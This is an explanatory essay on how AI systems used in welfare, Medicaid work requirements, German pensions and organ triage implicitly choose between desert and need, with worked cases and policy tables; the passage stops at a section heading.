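# AI in welfare, pensions and triage when people disagree about desert and need

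## Desert, need and the decisions AI takes part in

Governments and hospitals often have less to give than people ask for, whether flats or intensive-care beds, so officials have to choose who gets help. Many now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them choose. Two competing principles are that help should go to the people who have earned it and that it should go to the people who need it most. Most welfare systems combine the two, and people disagree about the mixture.

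Suppose a city's supported-housing programme has one place left and two applicants. Marta is 41, has a chronic lung disease and sleeps in her car. She left paid work in her twenties to look after her father and has paid almost nothing into social insurance. Peter is 58, in fair health, and has slept on a friend's sofa since he lost his flat. He has paid contributions for thirty years. Two caseworkers could agree on all these facts and still disagree about which should count. One might pick Marta because she is in worse condition, and the other might pick Peter because he has contributed far more. Using a computer program to rank the applicants does not avoid this disagreement, because the program also has to rank them on some basis.

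### Desert, entitlement and incentives

Philosophers use the word desert for what others owe a person because of something that person did or is. Many later writers start from Joel Feinberg's 1963 essay "Justice and Personal Desert". According to a summary by Grant Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, Feinberg holds that a person deserves something when there is "a certain sort of propriety" in their having it, and that propriety must come from some characteristic of the person or something they did earlier. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* gives the relation as a formula: S deserves M in virtue of B. S is the person, M is the thing deserved, and B is the desert basis, the fact that supposedly makes the person deserving. For example, Peter (S) deserves the flat (M) in virtue of thirty years of contributions (B).

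Nearly all the difficulty is in B. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) lists the bases that philosophers often propose for sharing out the gains of cooperation: contribution, effort and sacrifice. Peter has the stronger claim on contribution. Marta may well have the stronger claim on sacrifice, since she gave up a working life to care for her father. It is unclear who made more effort. So a caseworker or a program could not yet follow the instruction "give it to the more deserving applicant".

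Effort and achievement can also differ within a single task. The philosopher Michael Boylan imagines one person who receives a puzzle 80 per cent complete and finishes it, and another who starts from nothing and completes 80 per cent of it. By convention the first person gets the credit, despite doing only a quarter as much work as the second.

Many philosophers add that people must be responsible for their desert basis, the fact that makes them deserving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* collects counterexamples. For instance, customers who fall ill because a restaurant served them spoiled food deserve compensation, though they did nothing to cause their illness.

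Entitlement is what the rules in force give a person, whether or not they deserve or need it. Feinberg's example was the American presidency. Any natural-born citizen over thirty-five is eligible. A candidate deserves the office by being honest, intelligent and equipped with a good programme, but becomes entitled to it only by winning a majority of the electoral votes, so deserving candidates sometimes lose. If the city's rulebook gives the last place to whoever has waited longest, and Peter applied a week before Marta, then Peter is entitled to it. Anyone can look up whether he is entitled to the place, but not whether he deserves it.

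Almost no philosopher accepts that people deserve whatever the rules assign them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with the case of slavery, whose rules made strong and healthy people work without pay. It would be preposterous to conclude that they deserved to. Other considerations can also outweigh desert. Feinberg thought that a person's deserving something is always a reason to give it to them, but not always a conclusive one.

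People also confuse desert with incentives. A city might favour long-standing contributors so that others keep paying in. That is a reason about how other people will behave, whereas desert, on the standard view, rests on past and present facts about the person. A minority, including David Schmidtz, think that the person's future conduct can count too. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick offered a version of desert based entirely on incentives, in which a man deserves reward if rewarding him is expedient because it will lead him and others to do more of the same. The Oxford political theorist David Miller, in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, calls this "quasi-desert" and argues that it is not an adequate substitute for the ordinary idea.

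What a person deserves can differ from what it would be useful to give them. If a man holding a dozen hostages demands half an hour of television time, giving it to him may save twelve lives, but he does not deserve it. Conversely, if the city were about to close its contribution scheme permanently, favouring Peter would no longer encourage anyone to contribute, but he would deserve it as much as before.

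### Need, wants and expected benefit

Need is what a person must have to avoid serious harm or to live a minimally decent life. For Kuppler and colleagues, a person needs a resource if, without it, they would have less than the minimum anyone should have. This threshold is absolute, so it doesn't matter how far a person is below the richest. They base the content of the minimum on the work of Len Doyal and Ian Gough, who in 1991 named two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, meaning the ability to deliberate and make decisions. Doyal and Gough also listed what people require to meet those needs, including nutritious food, clean water, protective housing, health care and economic security. Peter falls short on housing, and Marta falls short on both housing and health.

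A want can be more intense than a need without becoming one, though some philosophers have found the line hard to defend. Richard Arneson has argued that a theory of justice that stays neutral between ways of life cannot separate a paraplegic person's wish for mobility from a gourmet's taste for rare champagne, because both preferences are unchosen and expensive to satisfy. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson thinks this shows what goes wrong when a theory tries to compensate for every kind of loss. She argues that society should instead secure particular kinds of goods. In her example, a careless driver causes a crash that injures her own leg and kills her son. The driver's grief may be much worse than her injury, but in Anderson's view society owes her surgery on the leg and nothing for the grief.

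Need is also different from expected benefit, the improvement that help would bring. A patient who will almost certainly die with or without an intensive-care bed has an enormous need but little to gain from the bed, while someone less ill might gain decades. Software can blur this distinction without anyone noticing. Kuppler and colleagues give the example of an employment agency with a limited number of places on support programmes. When someone registers as unemployed, the agency predicts whether they will still be out of work six months later and uses the prediction to allocate places. But the people who are likely to stay unemployed may not be the people a programme would help.

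In everyday speech, need can itself be a basis for desert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sick, abandoned child who, most of us would say, deserves care. This usage is fine, but it makes the disagreement over Marta and Peter harder to see. Both count as "deserving", and the disagreement becomes one about kinds of desert, so it is clearer to use "need" and "desert" for separate things.

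### Different principles for different relationships

In *Principles of Social Justice* (1999), Miller argues that neither desert nor need is the right principle in every case. What people owe one another depends on their relationship. In a close community with a shared identity, such as a family or a congregation, people should get what they need. In an association that people join for their own ends, such as a workplace, rewards should match contributions. Fellow citizens should have equal status, which Miller takes to include social rights that require a welfare state and some redistribution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his theory as pluralist, meaning that how much desert matters varies with the context and that someone has to weigh it against need when the two conflict.

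Miller's theory fits many ordinary judgements. The same person can approve of a bonus for the best salesman and be appalled by a parent who gives the cleverest child the most food. The theory is less help in deciding who gets the last flat. Peter can describe social insurance as an association that he paid into on the understanding that it would pay out, Marta can describe the country as a community that looks after its sick, and both are citizens. They would have to argue about what kind of relationship a housing programme belongs to. That argument may be easier to settle, but the facts in the file do not settle it either.

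### Whether anyone deserves anything

Defenders of desert usually begin with respect for persons. They argue that treating people as they deserve means treating them as responsible for what they do, and that a city that ignores Peter's thirty years treats those years as something that merely happened to him. Kuppler and colleagues point out that respect permits a desert rule but doesn't require one, because there are other ways of treating people as responsible. Miller adds that desert explains complaints almost everyone shares, such as those about racial pay gaps or bosses who promote their favourites.

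The best-known objection comes from John Rawls, who wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "no one deserves his place in the distribution of natural endowments". People don't earn their talents or the family they grow up in, and that family does much to form the character that enables them to make an effort. Many readers have concluded that nobody deserves what talent and effort bring. If Peter was healthy and came from a home where people kept regular hours, neither was his doing.

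Scholars dispute whether Rawls went that far. Bertram (2004), in *Rawls against desert*, argues that he did not. Bertram reads the sentence as being about the choice of a scheme of cooperation for a whole society, and as denying talented people any extra weight in that choice. The political theorist Jacob Levy replied in a comment on the post that Rawls's book does endorse the wider claim, but later partly conceded Bertram's point.

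The wider claim is hard to defend, whoever holds it. If people can deserve something only on a basis that they also deserve, they must deserve that basis on some further basis, and so on without end. Nobody would then deserve anything, not even an apology for an insult. Michael Zuckert made this objection to Rawls in 1981. Robert Nozick had already complained that a theory that prizes human dignity should not explain away everything admirable about people as the work of outside forces. Schmidtz, as Babcock describes his view, argues that people can come to deserve their talents through what they later do with them. Peter did not earn his good health at twenty, but on this view he could have come to deserve it by working for thirty years when he could have used it in other ways.

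Bertram also finds in Rawls two objections to rewarding desert that don't depend on the lottery of birth. The first is that reasonable citizens disagree about what makes a person deserving, so no workable public standard exists. The second is that even with a standard, no economic system could make rewards match it. Bertram asks whether Warren Buffett is more deserving than the firefighters of 11 September 2001, and expects Buffett would agree that he is not. Miller distinguishes three levels of argument against desert: attacks on the idea itself, doubts that society can find a coherent basis for it, and doubts that institutions could ever reward it. He judges Rawls's and Sidgwick's arguments unsound at each level.

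Tracking desert across an economy may be hopeless, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is easier in small, local settings, and a housing office can use contribution records. The more serious objection for the office is that these records may be a poor measure of desert. Illness and unpaid care shorten them, and high pay may increase the contributions they show. Feinberg doubted that high pay reflects desert at all. He thought that people deserve income only as compensation for burdens, as when refuse collectors earn extra for disagreeable work. Pay by desert alone would therefore leave everyone equally well off overall, and pay differences beyond that compensation would need another defence, such as incentives. If Feinberg is right, large contributions from a large salary are weak evidence that a person deserves a flat.

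In a housing office, the strongest objection to using desert is that people have no agreed standard for it. Surveys can measure how people disagree about what makes someone deserving, but they can't establish who is right, so it matters a great deal who has the authority to choose the basis for desert.

### Need, fault and luck

The argument for meeting people's needs starts from moral equality. If all human beings have the same worth, then each should be able to lead a recognisably human life, and nobody can do that without a minimum of health, shelter and control over their own affairs. This argument supports everyone having enough, but it gives no reason to object to inequality among people who already do, such as the gap between a millionaire and a billionaire.

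The usual complaint about judging claims by need is that how the need arose makes no difference. If Marta had lost her home through gambling, she would have the same lungs and sleep in the same car, so her need would be unchanged, but many people would feel differently about her claim. Critics of the welfare state, such as the political scientist Lawrence Mead, have turned that feeling into an argument that helping people regardless of what they do undermines their responsibility for their actions.

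Luck egalitarianism, a name Anderson coined for a group of theories she opposes, is meant to answer the complaint without abandoning the badly off. It holds that society should compensate people for misfortune they could not help and leave them with the results of their own choices. It draws on Ronald Dworkin's distinction between brute luck and option luck. Brute luck is what happens to a person regardless of anything they chose or could reasonably have foreseen, such as a congenital illness. Option luck is the outcome of a risk they chose to run, such as a lost bet.

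The view falls between the two principles, since people who are badly off get help under it, but only if their conduct doesn't rule them out. Peter would still get nothing for his thirty years, because the view compensates for bad luck and does not reward contribution. Marta might get nothing either. Eric Rakowski, the strictest luck egalitarian Anderson discusses, regards caring for relatives as a way of life that carers have chosen and cannot expect others to pay for.

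Anderson's main objection is that the theory leaves people without help. Suppose an uninsured driver causes a crash by making an illegal turn. He is on a respirator, and a court has already found him at fault. On Rakowski's version, he has no claim of justice to further treatment. If he survives but loses his sight, the post office may turn away his guide dog, although it must admit the guide dog of someone born blind. A mother who sensibly drops an insurance policy to buy food would also get no help if disaster struck.

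Anderson thinks the help demeans those who do qualify. They must show that they are inferior in health, talent or attractiveness, and she imagines a "State Equality Board" enclosing letters with the cheques to say it regrets that the recipient's abilities are worth so little to anybody. The state must also pry to judge how responsible each person was for each misfortune.

Luck egalitarians can answer that hardly any of them would leave the driver to die. Arneson supports compulsory pension contributions, and Philippe Van Parijs supports an unconditional basic income. Anderson knew this and objected to the reasons behind such schemes. She argued that the state still insults citizens if it makes them insure themselves because it thinks them too foolish to run their own lives. Amy Gutmann suggested to her the simpler amendment that some outcomes are so awful that nobody deserves them, careless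 drivers included. Anderson accepted the spirit of this, which is the hardest part of her case to resist, and emergency care should not be delayed to establish who was at fault.

Her own alternative, democratic equality, guarantees all law-abiding citizens the social conditions of their freedom and leaves individuals to bear other losses. But this guarantee gives the city little guidance when it has one flat and two people qualify for it. Contribution and fault then become relevant again, if only to break the tie.

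### What AI does in these decisions

The most familiar use of AI here is to score or rank people. Kuppler and colleagues split the work into two tasks. In the prediction task, a program learns from past cases how recorded facts, such as work history and age, relate to an outcome, and then estimates that outcome for a new person. In the decision task, a rule of the form "give amount R to person X if and only if X has attribute Y" turns the estimate into an allocation. Better statistics can improve the estimate of Y, but an agency has to choose Y on other grounds. If jobseekers are competing for places on a programme, a need rule gives the places to those whose resources fall below a set level. A desert rule might give them to those who have contributed most to public welfare or, on another view of what makes people deserving, to members of historically marginalised groups. A score that includes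 both need and desert requires a weight, which is a number that sets how much one counts relative to the other.

Agencies also use programs to flag cases for investigation. The programs compare claims with other records, or with patterns in past fraud and error, and send the unusual ones to an investigator. A flag is not officially a decision, but it can lead to a delayed payment or a demand for documents, which are hard to produce for someone who lives in a car. Flagging also bears on desert, because it casts doubt on a person's honesty.

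The newest systems are language models, programs that learn from very large quantities of text and write text in reply to instructions. A model can summarise Marta's application and her doctor's letter, draft a decision with reasons or, if the agency allows it, issue the decision. There may be no weight on need or desert that anyone can inspect, in which case the balance between them depends on the wording of the instructions and, where the instructions don't cover it, on what the model learned in training. An instruction to "prioritise deserving cases" gives the model a great deal of discretion, meaning choices that the rules leave to the official or system handling the case.

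Caseworkers have always had discretion, but AI can make a single choice govern many more cases. If a city has 200 caseworkers who each decide 50 housing applications a year, and some lean towards need and others towards contribution, an applicant's chances depend partly on who handles the file. That is unfair to the applicant, but no one caseworker's opinion governs all 10,000 applications. If the city replaces their judgement with a score, the same weight applies to every application. If an engineer sets ten years of contributions equal to one serious illness, perhaps without thinking of it as a moral question, the score will treat them as equal for every applicant until somebody changes the number. The advantage is that two people in the same position get the same answer. The weight is also written down, unlike the caseworkers' leanings, so the public can read it and object if the city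 publishes it.

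## Finding out which principle the rules already follow

An agency's rules already reflect a position on need and desert before it adopts AI, though the people who wrote them seldom stated it. Whoever configures a system for a housing office or a transplant service has to identify that position first. Otherwise the system may apply a principle that the legislature or the medical profession considered and rejected.

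### Local justice

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster studied how institutions make such choices in his 1992 book *Local Justice*. Local justice means the principles an institution uses to share out a particular scarce good or burden, such as kidneys or military service. These principles vary from field to field. A rule that seems fair for conscription is not necessarily fair for kidneys, and institutions rarely derive their rules from a general theory of justice.

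In *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, the computer scientist Das (2022) says that designers of AI systems should start from Elster's catalogue, which includes queues, lotteries, quotas and plain influence, as well as three principles that depend on how well off people are. Suppose three patients want the same treatment, and doctors can rate each one's health out of 100 with and without it.

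| Patient | Health without treatment | Health with treatment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Ben | 40 | 85 | 45 |
| Carla | 75 | 95 | 20 |

A hospital that follows greatest need treats Ana, one that follows best outcome treats Carla, and one that follows greatest gain treats Ben. Das finds all three principles in use. American homelessness services mostly look for the most vulnerable applicants. Some selective public schools take the pupils who will end up strongest. Army surgeons treat the wounded whom treatment can save before those who will recover or die anyway.

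What the patients have done makes no difference under any of the three. Where a field's rules do take account of desert, they do so through other facts, such as a work record. Das also repeats a warning from this literature that a series of decisions can each be locally just and still together disadvantage one group. A person whose illness keeps them out of steady work might lose a little under each of the pension, housing and health insurance rules, and no single office would see the total.

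### Reading a rule clause by clause

For each clause, a reader can identify the fact about the applicant that decides the outcome and imagine changing only that fact. The clause is based on need if the outcome changes when the applicant is sicker, and on contribution if it changes when she has worked longer. Exceptions are especially useful because they show what the drafters accepted as an excuse. The reader then marks every word that two competent officials could apply differently and every question that no clause covers.

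English homelessness law combines tests of need, blame and community membership. Under the Housing Act 1996, a council owes its main housing duty to an eligible applicant who is homeless, has a "priority need" and did not become homeless intentionally. The first two conditions are tests of need. Priority need covers pregnant women, people with dependent children and people who are vulnerable because of old age, illness or disability, among others. The condition on intentional homelessness concerns blame. A tenant who deliberately stopped paying an affordable rent may fail it, but someone who acted in good faith without knowing a relevant fact does not. The local connection test, which can move the duty to another council, concerns membership of a community.

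If Marta and Peter applied in England, Marta's lung disease would probably give her priority need. Peter is legally homeless because he has no right to stay on his friend's sofa, but he is in fair health and would probably not have priority need. His thirty years of contributions are not part of the test.

For years, councils decided whether a homeless applicant was "vulnerable" by comparing them with an ordinary homeless person. Many homeless people are ill, so a sick applicant could fail the test. In 2015, in *Hotak v Southwark*, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the comparison should be with an ordinary person who becomes homeless. The statute's wording stayed the same. A program trained on councils' decisions from before 2015 would have learned a meaning of "vulnerable" that the court later rejected.

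### Medicaid before and after the work requirement

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes, run by the states with some federal funding. It allows an unusually direct comparison between a means-tested benefit, which goes to people whose income or assets fall below a limit, and the same benefit when it also depends on conduct, which is called conditionality. The Congressional Research Service's *Work Requirements* (2025) classes both Medicaid and SNAP, the federal food aid programme, as means-tested. Only SNAP had a long-standing national work requirement.

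The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicaid, describes the earlier eligibility rules in *Medicaid Program; Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026). In states that had chosen to expand the programme, adults aged 19 to 64 qualified on income, household size, residence, and citizenship or immigration status. The income limit for a single person was $21,597 in 2025, according to *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* from KFF, a health policy research organisation. These rules used low income as a proxy for need. A healthy person qualified as readily as a sick one, because the need was being unable to pay for care if it became necessary.

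In July 2025 the U.S. Congress added a test of conduct for this group in *OBBBA Work Requirements Sec. 71119*, part of President Trump's tax and spending law. States must start applying the test by 1 January 2027. The main provisions are sorted below by the fact each one depends on.

| Provision | Deciding fact | Principle it fits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income limit | Current income | Need | Little |
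| 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, or half-time study | Recent conduct | Contribution, or an incentive to work | What counts as community service |
| Alternatively, monthly income of at least $580 | Recent income | Contribution, as measured by money | How many months the state checks |
| Exclusion for people caring for a child of 13 or under or a disabled person | Care for someone else | Need of the person in care, or a wider idea of contribution | Who counts as a carer |
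| Exclusion for people who are "medically frail" | Illness, disability or addiction | Need, or inability to comply | How ill, and on what proof |
| Exceptions for short-term hardship | Events such as a hospital stay or a local disaster | Blamelessness | Whether a state grants them at all |

The stated purposes are harder to sort than the clauses. Congress placed the section under the heading "Increasing Personal Accountability", which suggests desert. CMS mostly argues from consequences, saying that work improves health and independence and that the change will help reserve coverage for the most vulnerable. It also writes that for able-bodied adults Medicaid should be "a short-term hand up, not a lifetime handout". According to *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, supporters want to stop people getting benefits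 they don't deserve and to save $300 billion over a decade. A designer would fill the gaps differently depending on which of these purposes they took as a guide.

The $580 figure is the federal minimum wage of $7.25 multiplied by 80 hours. Someone paid $58 an hour therefore complies after 10 hours' work, while someone on the minimum wage needs all 80. If desert is based on effort, this clause measures it badly. It makes more sense as a convenience for states, which have wage records but almost no records of effort.

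The period that states examine matters as much. They must look at one month before an application and may look at up to three. Peter's thirty years therefore don't count if he was out of work last month and isn't excused, so the rule does not measure lifetime contribution. Marta would have been exempt from the test while she was caring for her father, provided that he was disabled. Congress could have counted such care as a qualifying activity, alongside community service, but exempted carers instead. The result for a carer is the same, but the exemption leaves it unclear whether Congress thought she was contributing or merely unavailable for work.

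The list of frail people includes anyone "with a substance use disorder". This exclusion applies however the addiction began, so it doesn't depend on blame, even though the law's heading mentions personal accountability. CMS narrowed the frailty exclusion in June 2026. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *New Federal Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements Rule Threatens Coverage for Vulnerable Americans* (2026), a critical guide to the regulation, explains that a person's condition must now "significantly impair" their ability to work or take part in the other activities. Congress had set a similar condition for physical, intellectual and developmental disabilities, but not for addiction or serious illness.

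### How states check, and what happened in Nebraska

Congress told states to use information they already hold, such as payroll data and medical claims, before asking people for documents. Tolbert, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready*, surveyed the 43 states (counting Washington, DC) then expected to apply the test. Six intended to use AI to process documents, match data or support staff. Thirty-two planned to look for frailty in Medicaid claims, and ten of those had identified diagnosis and procedure codes to look for or planned to. Nebraska's index of such codes runs to nearly 300 pages, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In practice, that index defines frailty for anyone in the state whose case a computer decides.

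Officials in eight states told Tolbert and colleagues that matching could probably settle between 60 and 80 per cent of current enrollees' cases. New applicants are harder, because they have no Medicaid claims to search. Marta, applying for the first time from her car, would have nothing in the database to show that she is seriously ill. For the first year, federal rules let states accept an applicant's word about an illness instead of asking a doctor to confirm it, but Fortune's *Trump's new Medicaid rules will kick in, and GOP states are tougher* (2026) reports that at least six states wanted documents immediately. Some applicants may be too frail to work and unable to afford a doctor to confirm it.

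Nebraska went first, testing new applicants from 1 May 2026 and existing enrollees from 1 July. *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026), from the Georgetown Center for Children and Families, reports that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or failed to get it by the end of September. Of those who lost coverage at renewal, 92 per cent had not supplied information the state requested. The centre, which opposes the policy, blames red tape rather than idleness, but the figure does not establish this, since people who were not working might also have ignored the request. Either way, the state ended coverage for most of those who lost it at renewal without finding out whether they had worked, which was supposed to decide their eligibility.

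The data also show which contributions a state can detect. Of the 2,449 people who kept their coverage through qualifying activities, 97 per cent met the $580 income threshold, and the other 70 or so qualified through hours of work, volunteering or study. Of all those who kept coverage, 61 per cent were exempted by the state, mostly as parents or as medically frail.

Nebraska's health department calls the rollout very successful. By its figures, reported in NPR's *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (2026), 86 per cent of affected applicants met the requirement or qualified for an exclusion, and 93 per cent of existing enrollees kept their coverage. Those rates don't rule out serious mistakes in individual cases. Eli McCreary of Omaha, then 64, had struggled with drug addiction for decades and had diabetes, chronic lung disease and newly diagnosed kidney cancer. He told NPR that a hospital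 said he was no longer insured and a call-centre worker then said he had not met his work requirement. He cancelled a scan and other tests. His addiction and his cancer each look like grounds for exclusion from the work requirement under the wording Congress used.

AI might reduce such mistakes. Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Could Help to Implement Health Policy* describes an August 2026 article in *JAMA Health Forum* that suggests states use AI to keep eligible people enrolled. A program that searched medical records for reasons to exempt someone could have found many in McCreary's. The same program could also search for reasons to remove people, and the statute does not specify how much effort a state should put into each.

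On 13 November 2026 the administration allowed states to wait until July 2027 before denying or ending coverage, Galewitz (2026) reports in *It’s the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid*. It gave them until 11 December to decide. States that accept must still check people's compliance during the extra months. By 24 November about a dozen had said they would take the extra time, according to ABC News, while Iowa kept its start date of 1 December. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, want to repeal the requirement, though the president could veto a repeal. Anyone building a system for these rules has to allow for the possibility that Congress will remove the conduct test.

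### Pensions and the wider idea of contribution

An earnings-related pension is a contributory benefit, which means that it depends on what a person has paid in, and here Peter's thirty years finally count. Germany's formula is among the simplest. For someone who retires at the normal age, the monthly pension is

pension = earnings points × pension value.

A year on the national average wage earns one point, and a year on half that wage earns half a point. The most anyone can earn is roughly two points a year. From July 2025 each point was worth €40.79 a month.

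Suppose Peter earned the average wage throughout his thirty years of work. He has 30 points and a pension of about €1,224. Marta worked for five years on half the average wage, so she has 2.5 points and a pension of about €102. Her lung disease doesn't affect the amount. Peter's effort doesn't either, because points are based on pay. If he had done the same work for half the wage, his pension would be half as large.

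Germany also credits some people with contributions they did not make from wages. Long-term care insurance pays contributions for a person who looks after a disabled relative for at least ten hours a week and does no more than thirty hours of paid work. The carer earns between about a sixth and nine-tenths of a point a year, depending mainly on how much care the relative needs. If Marta had looked after her father for twelve years at half a point a year, she would have 6 more points, raising her pension to about €347.

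Changing one fact about a case at a time shows which principle the rules follow. A rich carer gets the same credit as a poor one, but a carer whose father needs more help gets more credit. So the credit rewards care as a contribution, regardless of the carer's own need.

For unemployment, by contrast, the credit depends on past earnings. While someone receives insurance-based unemployment benefit, the employment agency pays pension contributions on 80 per cent of their previous wage. A well-paid worker gains more points this way than a badly paid one, so the credit reflects earlier contributions rather than present need. People who move on to the means-tested benefit for jobseekers gain no points.

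Pensioners who still have too little can get a means-tested minimum. In 2025 it raised the income of a single person with no more than €10,000 in savings to €563 a month plus reasonable rent and heating. The table assumes housing costs of €450 and ignores deductions for health insurance.

| Working life | Points | Pension | Total after any top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter, 30 years on average pay | 30 | €1,224 | €1,224 |
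| Peter, 30 years on half average pay | 15 | €612 | €1,013 |
| Peter, 33 years on half average pay | 16.5 | €673 | €1,285 |
| Marta, 5 years on half average pay | 2.5 | €102 | €1,013 |
| Marta, with 12 years of credited care | 8.5 | €347 | €1,013 |

Marta's care credit adds €245 to her contributory pension, but the welfare office cuts her means-tested top-up by the same amount, so her total doesn't change. Peter's thirty years on half pay leave him with exactly the same total as Marta.

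In the third row, desert matters again. A pensioner with at least 33 qualifying years may keep part of the pension on top of the minimum, in this case about €272. The German parliament counts years spent raising children or caring for relatives towards the 33, but not years on unemployment benefit. It has therefore put a contribution test inside a benefit for people in need, though the benefit's title, which translates as basic security in old age, doesn't mention one.

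### Triage and the exclusion of blame

Hospitals come closest to a pure need rule in the emergency department. Under the Manchester Triage System, which many European hospitals use, a nurse places each patient in one of five categories according to their symptoms. Patients in the top category see a doctor at once, and those in the bottom category may wait four hours. The nurse may ask how an accident happened, because a fall from a roof suggests hidden injuries, but whether the patient was to blame for the fall does not affect the category.

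Urgency is enough to set the order when everyone will eventually be treated. When some people will go without, as with intensive-care beds in a pandemic, hospitals also consider expected benefit. Das points to research he did with Nguyen and Garnett on the "price of fairness", meaning the total welfare a society gives up by following a fairness rule. In their study, serving the most vulnerable first often gave up more welfare than serving those who would gain the most. Transplant services commonly favour the sickest patients on the waiting list, even where operating earlier on healthier ones might save more life overall. Das attributes this to people not wanting to live in a society that might abandon them.

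Doctors leave blame out partly because they lack the time and evidence to establish fault, and because patients who expect a penalty will lie about what they drank or took. They are also wary of repeating what happened in Seattle in the 1960s, when a committee chose which patients would get kidney dialysis, then extremely scarce. It relied heavily on "social worth", which in practice meant economic status and the members' own values.

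The rules don't exclude desert completely, and what remains tends to be credit for good conduct. American kidney rules give priority to people who have donated a kidney. Israel gives some priority to people who registered as organ donors years before they fell ill.

The hard case is alcohol-related liver disease, for which many transplant programmes have required patients to stop drinking for six months before they can join the waiting list. One medical argument for the wait is that some livers recover once the drinking stops, so it identifies people who don't need a transplant. Another is that a patient who goes back to heavy drinking may damage the new liver, which lowers the expected benefit. The moral argument is that these patients brought the illness on themselves. Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler made a careful version of this argument in 1991. They accepted that alcoholism is a disease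 but held patients responsible for not seeking treatment, and concluded that they should have lower priority than people who fell ill through no fault of their own. Carl Cohen and Martin Benjamin replied in the same year that doctors do not apply such a test to other patients whose habits have harmed them.

Medical reasons and blame support different rules for patients with severe alcohol-related hepatitis who do not respond to drugs, because most of them die well before the six months of abstinence are up. A French and Belgian team under Philippe Mathurin reported in 2011 on 26 such patients who received transplants without the wait. After six months 77 per cent were alive, against 23 per cent of similar patients who had no transplant, and three of the 26 later returned to drinking. The team had selected its patients strictly, for family support among other things, and chose fewer than 2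 per cent of those admitted with the condition. The study shows that a fixed period excludes some people who would benefit greatly, though not that abstinence is irrelevant in general. A programme whose reasons are medical should therefore assess each patient's risk of relapse. If it keeps the six months for everyone, medical reasons no longer explain the rule, and a designer who copied it into software would be copying a judgement about blame.

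Some programmes defend strict rules by arguing that the public might stop donating organs if drinkers receive them. This is an argument from incentives, and it would fail if donations did not fall.

### The British liver score

Blame plays no part in the dispute over how the UK allocates livers, which shows how much room for disagreement is left once everybody accepts expected benefit. In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible, began to offer most livers from dead donors through a national ranking. Its Transplant Benefit Score uses 28 facts about the patient and the donor to make two predictions, and subtracts one from the other:

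score = expected survival over five years with the transplant − expected survival over five years without it.

Critics objected that the score worked against young patients. The *Financial Times* reported on the complaint in 2023, using the case of Sarah Meredith, a young woman with cystic fibrosis. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the paper that patients under 45 could not score highly enough for priority, however ill they were. A 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues also found that the score disadvantaged younger patients.

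The five-year limit explains much of this. For example, a patient of 30 might expect to live 2.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, while a patient of 60 might expect 1.5 years without and 4 with. Their scores are the gains of 2 and 2.5 years, so the older patient comes first, although the younger one might live for decades with the new liver. Because the calculation excludes anything after five years, a younger patient's resilience mostly counts as a reason they can wait.

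NHS Blood and Transplant replied that fewer patients had died on the waiting list under the new scheme. This strongly supports the scheme as a whole, but it does not address a complaint about who bears the remaining risk. A short horizon has a statistical justification, since predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. A lifetime horizon would also push older patients down the list, which many people would call unfair too. The number of years is therefore a moral choice as well as a technical one, and a patient who read that livers go to those who "benefit most" could not have guessed what the number was.

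### Gaps that rules usually leave

A caseworker can ignore a gap in the rules until a case falls into it, but a computer program has to do something with every case from its first day. Unless someone with authority fills the gap beforehand, a default setting or a contractor's guess will fill it. Four kinds of gap appear in nearly every field.

- Vague terms. States told Tolbert and colleagues that they did not know what "significant relationship" meant for a carer, or how to calculate half-time study. CMS declined to define some terms while warning states of audits and penalties, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families, so two people in the same circumstances may get different answers in different states.
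- Hardship exceptions. Congress let states excuse people in counties where unemployment reaches 8 per cent or one and a half times the national rate, whichever is lower. Missouri and Oklahoma told the KFF survey that they would not use this exception, and Indiana and Iowa planned to adopt no hardship exceptions at all. An unemployed person there may be blameless and still lose coverage. Other rules simply allow for "exceptional circumstances" and give no examples.
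- The order of a queue. English councils must give "reasonable preference" for social housing to several groups, including homeless people and those who need to move for medical reasons. Within limits, each council decides how to rank people inside those groups. Some have given extra priority to applicants who work or volunteer, which lets desert back in after the statute has dealt with need.
- Whom to investigate. Most benefit rules state what an applicant must prove and leave officials to decide whose proof to doubt. Das cites work on applicants who misreport facts to improve their scores, which found that later audits can encourage honesty. But somebody must choose whom to audit, and the welfare fraud scandals of recent years grew out of choices of that kind.

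## Turning need and desert into data

A computer cannot follow an instruction to house "whoever needs it most" until somebody chooses a recorded quantity to represent need. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) compares this to a common practice in social science, where researchers who cannot observe something directly record an indicator that they assume varies with it.

An institution can use the same kind of prediction to allocate by desert or by need. In an example from that paper, a university predicts each researcher's h-index, a measure of how much someone has published and how often others cite that work. The university might interview the job candidates with the highest predictions because they deserve a job, and offer a support programme to the employees with the lowest because they need help.

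Choosing an indicator can also replace one principle with another. Suppose a city's councillors vote to house the neediest applicants. The data team has hospital bills but no record of anyone's suffering, so it ranks applicants by how much hospital care they are likely to use. Many heavy users of hospitals are in great need, but this ranking puts people who avoid doctors at the bottom of the list, which the councillors did not vote to do.

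### Asking people about their troubles

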